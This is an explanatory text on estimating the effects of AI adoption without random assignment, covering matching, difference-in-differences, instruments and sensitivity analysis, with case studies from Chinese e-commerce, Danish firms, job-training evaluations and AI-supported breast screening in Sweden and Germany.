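Selection also occurred at publication. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but outsiders can't check whether the redacted evidence supports those conclusions.

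## Estimating effects without random assignment

Many organizations have already given AI to whoever wanted it, so researchers studying them can no longer assign access at random and have to build a comparison group from existing records. They mostly use matching, difference-in-differences and instrumental variables, and each method relies on an assumption about why some people adopted the tool and others didn't.

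### Matching

Matching compares each adopter with non-adopters who look the same in the records. Suppose a school with the hypothetical study assistant knows whether each student scored high or low last year.

| Last year's score | Share of adopters | Share of non-adopters | Non-adopters' average this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 25% | 110 |
| Low | 30% | 75% | 90 |

The non-adopters average 95 overall. If they had the adopters' mix of high and low scorers, they would average 0.7 × 110 + 0.3 × 90 = 104. The adopters average 110, so matching gives an effect of 6 points instead of the raw gap of 15. The true effect was 4 points, so matching removed 9 of the 11 points of selection bias. The other 2 come from something the school didn't record, such as motivation.

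Exact matches become harder to find as the number of characteristics grows. Ten yes-or-no facts about a student, for example, make 1,024 combinations. Researchers therefore often use all the recorded facts to estimate each person's probability of adopting the tool, called the propensity score. They then match adopters with non-adopters who have similar scores, or give more weight to the non-adopters who most resemble adopters.

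The method assumes that among people with the same recorded characteristics X, adopters and non-adopters would have done equally well without the tool:

E[Y₀ | D=1, X] = E[Y₀ | D=0, X]

Economists call this assumption unconfoundedness. Matching also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of adopter has some similar non-adopters. Researchers can check overlap directly, but they can't check unconfoundedness, because nobody sees how adopters would have scored without the tool. Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, recommend an indirect check called a placebo test, which applies the same method to something the tool can't have changed, such as scores from before it existed. If the method finds an "effect" there, the matched groups still differ.

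### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences, the method used in the Danish study of chatbots and pay, compares how adopters changed over time with how non-adopters changed. It assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the tool, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. If the groups were already diverging before anyone adopted the tool, the assumption probably doesn't hold.

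Similar trends beforehand don't prove that the assumption holds, because people often adopt a tool just when something else changes. A well-known example from job training is the Ashenfelter dip, named after the economist Orley Ashenfelter. Suppose a worker who normally earns $20,000 loses a job, earns $12,000 that year, joins a training program and then earns $19,000. The estimated gain from the program may be as high as $7,000, although the worker might have recovered without it. The same problem arises when a student turns to a chatbot after an unusually bad exam.

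### Instruments

Charter-school lottery offers are an instrument because they change who attends and affect scores only through attendance. Without a lottery, researchers look for a chance event that had a similar effect.

Suppose some schools' software contracts expired in 2026, and 50% of those schools then bought the study assistant, compared with 20% of other schools. If students at the schools with expiring contracts score 1.2 points higher on average than students at other schools, the estimated effect of the assistant is 1.2 ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) = 4 points. This calculation assumes that expiry dates are unrelated to how good a school is. It also assumes that an expiring contract affects scores only by leading schools to buy the assistant.

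If the schools with expiring contracts also bought new laptops, and the laptops added 0.6 points, the assistant's true effect would be (1.2 − 0.6) ÷ 0.30 = 2 points. An instrument that barely changes adoption magnifies such errors, just as a lottery offer that barely changes attendance does. Other warning signs are expiry dates that predict scores from before the assistant existed, or scores at schools that could not buy it.

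### Online sellers in China

Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a large Chinese e-commerce platform that built AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024 sellers could generate product images, videos and titles, and from July the system also helped with promotions, customer service and reports. The first month was free, and each month after that cost 99 yuan (about $14). The platform recorded every AI request and every shop's monthly sales from October 2023 to July 2025.

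One study combined matching with difference-in-differences. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mainly because the number of orders rose by 47.0%.

A seller's plans could explain part of this. Someone who has just found a good supplier and is about to list 50 new products has an obvious use for software that writes listings. That seller's past sales would look like those of a matched seller with no such plan, and the two shops' sales would diverge in the month of adoption. If a quarter of adopters had been about to triple their sales anyway and the rest had stayed level, average sales would have risen by 50% without AI.

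Barwick and colleagues also used instruments and report that the results confirm the main estimate, which is a useful check if the instruments are unrelated to sellers' plans. They also looked for patterns that AI should produce. The gains were largest for sellers that had faced the highest costs relative to sales, and in markets where demand was hard to predict. Adopters spent less staff time per order, which a plan to expand wouldn't obviously explain.

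Competition between sellers could also distort the comparison. If adopters' sales had risen by 20% and non-adopters had lost 21% of their sales to them, the gap would still be about 52% (1.20 ÷ 0.79 = 1.52), but a platform where everyone adopted would grow by much less than that. Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI mostly expanded the market, because the product categories where they expected AI to help most had higher sales by existing sellers and more new sellers.

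The size of the effect is still a reason for caution. A 51.6% increase would give a shop that sells a million yuan of goods a year about 43,000 yuan more in monthly sales for a 99-yuan subscription. Unless AI would have done less for the shops that didn't subscribe, they were all passing up a very good deal. Two of the researchers, Fang and Yuan, also worked on the randomized experiments at an online retailer, where the largest gain in sales was 16.3%. Those experiments tested one use of AI at a time at a large company, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a true effect of 51.6% would be exceptional.

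### Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023

Plans that researchers can't observe could also make AI appear to reduce employment. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, links an official survey of firms' technology use to monthly records of every wage payment in the country. It compares firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

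Adopters were larger than non-adopters and employed more people in jobs that AI can affect. To account for these differences, the researchers projected each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 forward and measured how far its actual employment departed from that projection. Relative to these projections, adopters' employment was 6% lower than non-adopters' after two years and 11% lower by late 2025.

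The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whose employment was about 15% below trend. Firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Employment at adopters was about 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% below in the others.

Strategy is an obvious unmeasured difference between firms. A manager who decides in 2023 to hold down costs might freeze hiring and buy AI as part of the same plan, and the freeze would have happened without the AI. Bonin and colleagues say that a firm's overall strategy probably determines both its AI use and its employment, and they do not claim to have found a causal effect.

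The way Bonin and colleagues projected each firm's path could also produce a gap. Suppose that after the pandemic adopters had grown 4 percentage points a year faster than they could sustain, while non-adopters had grown at their normal rate. By late 2025 the adopters would be about 11% below their projected paths even if nobody had used AI, and the gap would have widened steadily, as the observed gap did. Bonin and colleagues report that both groups followed their trends almost identically in the two years before 2023, but this is weaker support than it sounds because they estimated the trends from those same years. If each trend is a straight line, a firm's employment in those years will lie evenly around it whatever happens next.

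The pattern across occupations is better evidence that AI played a part, because a general slowdown would have affected jobs exposed to AI and unexposed jobs more evenly. But the hiring boom in 2021 and 2022 may have been concentrated in exposed jobs such as programming.

In the other Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours for whole workplaces or individual workers, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. By contrast, Bonin and colleagues' gap was already about 6% after two years. The studies cover different firms and define adoption differently, so both could be right, but neither is a benchmark for the other, and only an experiment could provide one.

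### LaLonde's test

The economist Robert LaLonde checked such methods against an experiment in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). The experiment was the National Supported Work program, which gave disadvantaged Americans a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months in the mid-1970s and chose participants at random from qualified applicants. LaLonde kept the program's trainees but replaced the randomly chosen control group with people from two national surveys. If the statistical methods worked, they would give the same answer as the experiment.

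The table shows men's average earnings in 1982 dollars. The trainees earned $3,066 in 1975, before the program, and $5,976 in 1978, after it. The last two columns follow from these averages.

| Comparison group | Earnings in 1975 | Earnings in 1978 | Trainees' lead in 1978 | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized controls | $3,027 | $5,090 | $886 | $847 |
| Survey A, male household heads | $19,056 | $21,542 | −$15,566 | $424 |
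| Survey A, only men out of work | $2,611 | $5,279 | $697 | $242 |
| Survey B, all men | $13,650 | $14,846 | −$8,870 | $1,714 |
| Survey B, only poor men out of work | $2,729 | $7,277 | −$1,301 | −$1,638 |

The program raised men's earnings by about $886. A simple comparison with the surveys would have suggested that it cost them thousands of dollars. Choosing survey members with earnings like the trainees' helped, but the estimates still ranged from a loss of $1,301 to a gain of $697. Difference-in-differences estimates ranged from a loss of $1,638 to a gain of $1,714. Without the experiment, an analyst would have had no good way to choose among these figures.

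Difference-in-differences failed for women on welfare because the groups being compared did not have parallel earnings trends. Women could enter the program only if they were unemployed and had hardly worked in the previous six months, so many of them would have found more work later anyway. The randomized controls' earnings rose by $2,942 between 1975 and 1979 without the program, while the survey groups' earnings rose by only $233 to $1,684. As a result, the method estimated the program's effect at $2,126 to $3,578 using the survey groups, compared with $833 using the randomized controls.

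### The dispute over matching

Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached the opposite conclusion in 1999. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which left 185 trainees, or 62% of LaLonde's. In this group the experiment showed a gain of $1,794, and matching on propensity scores gave similar figures. Dehejia and Wahba argued that their methods succeeded by discarding the survey members who didn't resemble the trainees.

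Imbens and Xu repeated the analysis with ten methods, including several that use machine learning. When they used one of the surveys and removed people without a good match, the estimates centred on the experimental result. With the other survey, the experiment showed a gain of $306 for the remaining trainees, but every matched estimate was a loss. Estimates for LaLonde's original group of men were also mostly losses.

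Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test on earnings in 1975, before the training. Every method estimated a large negative effect on these earnings, though the program couldn't have affected them. The close match in Dehejia and Wahba's data was therefore probably partly luck, and Imbens and Xu think it may have given researchers false confidence. The matched groups had similar records, but the trainees had some disadvantage that the records didn't include.

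The same methods did well on a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that Imbens and Xu describe. The survey recorded players' earnings for six years before they won, and its data passed the placebo tests. Six years of earnings probably capture much of what makes people different, as earlier test scores seem to have done for Boston's charter-school students.

### Measuring the bias with 37 trials

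In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) also studied job training, but with far more data than LaLonde, whose larger survey had about 16,000 men. They linked tax records from 1999 to 2025 for 327 million American adults to the records of 105,216 people who had joined training programs.

Researchers fitted a machine-learning model to data on people who had not joined a training program, to predict earnings from work history, industry, demographics and neighbourhood. They used it to predict what each trainee would have earned without the program. A second model estimated how likely each person was to join, and the researchers used both models to estimate the program's effect on earnings.

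The tax records don't include motivation, so they did not assume that this removed all the selection bias. They compared their estimates with the results of 37 randomized trials of 24 programs, run between 2000 and 2019, and measured how far apart the two usually were. Their error, on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, was 60% smaller than that of the simpler methods in earlier research. It was about the same size as the uncertainty in the trials.

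Knowing the usual error makes it possible to give an honest range for a program that never had a trial. Suppose the method estimates a gain of $1,500 for a new program, with a standard error of $300 from chance alone. The usual range would be about $910 to $2,090. If past comparisons with trials show that selection typically adds an error of $500 in either direction, the combined standard error is √(300² + 500²) = $583, and the range widens to about $360 to $2,640. (These dollar figures are invented.)

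Chetty leads an organization that uses these methods to invest in training programs, so he has an interest in their success. But the comparison with trials is a much stronger test than most studies of adopters undergo. It worked because the researchers could follow people's earnings for many years, find close matches in a population of hundreds of millions, and check their answers against many trials that measured the same outcome.

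Some AI studies have good historical data. The Danish pay records cover everyone every month, and many school systems test children every year. Other studies have very little. The Chinese platform's records begin only about six months before the first AI tools came out, and few people have years of records on their loneliness or how long their work tasks take.

AI research has far fewer comparisons between randomized and non-randomized estimates. Many randomized trials of AI exist, but they test different tools on different outcomes, and few can be compared with an estimate from people who chose to adopt the same tool. Where both exist, the gap can be large. Heavy users of Khan Academy in Arlington had a lead two to three times the trial's effect, and new customer-service agents at Alibaba improved by more than twice the AI effect measured in the trial. A few cases can't show how the errors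 are distributed, and the distribution may change as AI spreads from enthusiasts to everyone else. The error Chetty and colleagues measured for training programs doesn't apply to chatbots.

A single trial can help correct for selection in much larger data sets. *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2025) compares American school-district data with a randomized experiment in Tennessee. In the district data, small classes seemed to affect test scores in the opposite direction from the experiment, and adjusting for students' recorded characteristics did not change this. Using the experiment to correct for selection brought the district estimates into line with the experimental ones. The paper could then use the district data to estimate that cutting class sizes by 25% raises high-school graduation by 0.7 percentage points. A district with one good trial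 of an AI tutor could use the same approach to estimate the tutor's long-term effects.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Breast screening is one of the few areas where researchers have tested AI on a large scale both with and without random assignment. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it.

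The totals behind these percentages include cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed later, usually within two years. In the AI group, screening found 338 cancers and doctors diagnosed about 82 more later, so the share found by screening is 338 ÷ 420. The rate of later cancers was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily explain that difference.

The German study, PRAIM, has not yet reported on cancers that appeared later, so the two studies can be compared only on how many cancers screening found per 1,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives those figures for the Swedish trial.

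In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists chose whether to open each examination in a viewer with AI or in their usual software. An examination counted in the AI group if either of its two readers used the AI viewer.

During the study, the researchers learned that radiologists were sorting their cases. Radiologists could see which examinations the AI had marked "normal" in the worklist before choosing a viewer. Some read all the normal ones in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI viewer lacked a synchronized zoom, which helps with suspicious images, and marks made in one viewer didn't display properly in the other when colleagues met to discuss a case.

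The AI group therefore contained easier examinations. The AI marked 59.4% of them as normal, compared with 53.3% in the group without AI, and hardly any examinations marked normal contained cancer. If detection rates for each type of case had been the same in both groups, the AI group would have had about 5.2 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.0 in the group without AI, so selection alone lowered the AI group's detection rate by about 13%.

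Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. The AI had assessed every examination, including those that radiologists read without it, so the researchers knew which ones it had marked as normal. They used this mark and the identities of the two radiologists to estimate the propensity score p, the probability that at least one of the two had used the AI viewer. They gave each examination read with AI a weight of 1 − p and every other examination a weight of p.

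Suppose one pair of radiologists reads 1,000 examinations marked normal, 800 of them with AI, and 1,000 other examinations, 200 of them with AI. Each examination is weighted by the share of its category that the pair read the other way, with or without AI. The normal-marked examinations then count as 800 × 0.2 = 160 with AI and 200 × 0.8 = 160 without. The others count as 200 × 0.8 = 160 with AI and 800 × 0.2 = 160 without. After weighting, the examinations read with AI and those read without it have the same mix of the two categories. A pair that always used the AI viewer would get a weight of zero, because it has no examinations read without AI for comparison.

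| Cancers found per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, random assignment | 6.4 | 5.0 | 29% | 9% to 51% |
| Germany, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% | – |
| Germany, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% | 5.7% to 30.8% |

Adjustment moved the German result towards the Swedish one, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But the studies used different AI systems in different ways, so their agreement isn't a clean test of the method. In Sweden the AI sent most examinations to one radiologist instead of two, while in Germany two radiologists still read each one and the AI warned them if they seemed to have missed something.

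The results also agree less well for invasive cancers, which have begun to spread into surrounding tissue. AI found 24% more of them in Sweden (interval 4% to 48%) and 7.8% more in Germany (interval from 4.3% fewer to 21.3% more). Much of the overall gain in detection in Germany came from early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, are sceptical of the German figure. Across five studies without random assignment, including PRAIM, AI raised detection by 22%. In three stronger studies, which used random assignment or had AI and radiologists read the same images, the gain averaged 13%, with a range that included no gain. Selection bias would produce this pattern of larger and more precise gains in the weaker designs, and the reviewers note that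 radiologists who opted into AI may differ in experience or workload.

PRAIM's adjustment addresses much of that objection by comparing examinations that the same pair read with and without AI, so a pair that is good at finding cancer is good in both groups. Radiologists may still have chosen the AI viewer at times when they would have found more cancers anyway. Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis with a pretend intervention in place of the AI. The estimated effect was 0.8%, close to the expected zero, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate bias.

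### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to produce a result by itself. For PRAIM, suppose that some examinations have a hidden feature that multiplies the chance of finding a cancer by k. For example, the radiologist may have been fresh rather than tired. If the feature is present in a share p₁ of the AI group and p₀ of the other group, then:

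measured ratio = true ratio × (1 + p₁(k − 1)) ÷ (1 + p₀(k − 1))

PRAIM's measured ratio is 1.176. If AI had no effect, the true ratio would be 1 and the hidden feature would have to account for the full 1.176. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that 20% of the examinations read without AI have the feature.

| The feature multiplies detection by | Share of the AI group that must have it to explain the 17.6% gain | Share needed to explain a 5.7% gain, the low end of the interval |
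|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 33% |
| 2 | 41% | 27% |
| 3 | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 28% | 23% |

If fresh radiologists found 1.5 times as many cancers, a very large difference, they would have had to read 59% of the AI examinations and only 20% of the others to explain the 17.6% gain. That is hard to believe when the same people were working through the same worklists. A feature that raises detection by only 10% couldn't explain the gain even if it were present in every AI examination and in none of the others.

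The 20% is arbitrary, but a limit holds whatever the share. If the feature is r times as common in the AI group, the most it can multiply the measured ratio by is:

k × r ÷ (k + r − 1)

This reaches 1.176 when k and r are both 1.63. If the feature is less than 1.63 times as common in the AI group, it must multiply detection by more than 1.63, and vice versa. For the 5.7% gain, k and r would both need to be 1.30.

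The sorting that made the researchers change their plan lowered the AI group's expected detection rate by about 13%, so correcting for it alone raises the measured ratio by a factor of about 1.14. To explain the whole 17.6%, a hidden difference would have to distort the comparison more than this sorting did, and in the opposite direction. But one less than half as strong as the sorting would be enough to bring the low end of the interval down to no effect.
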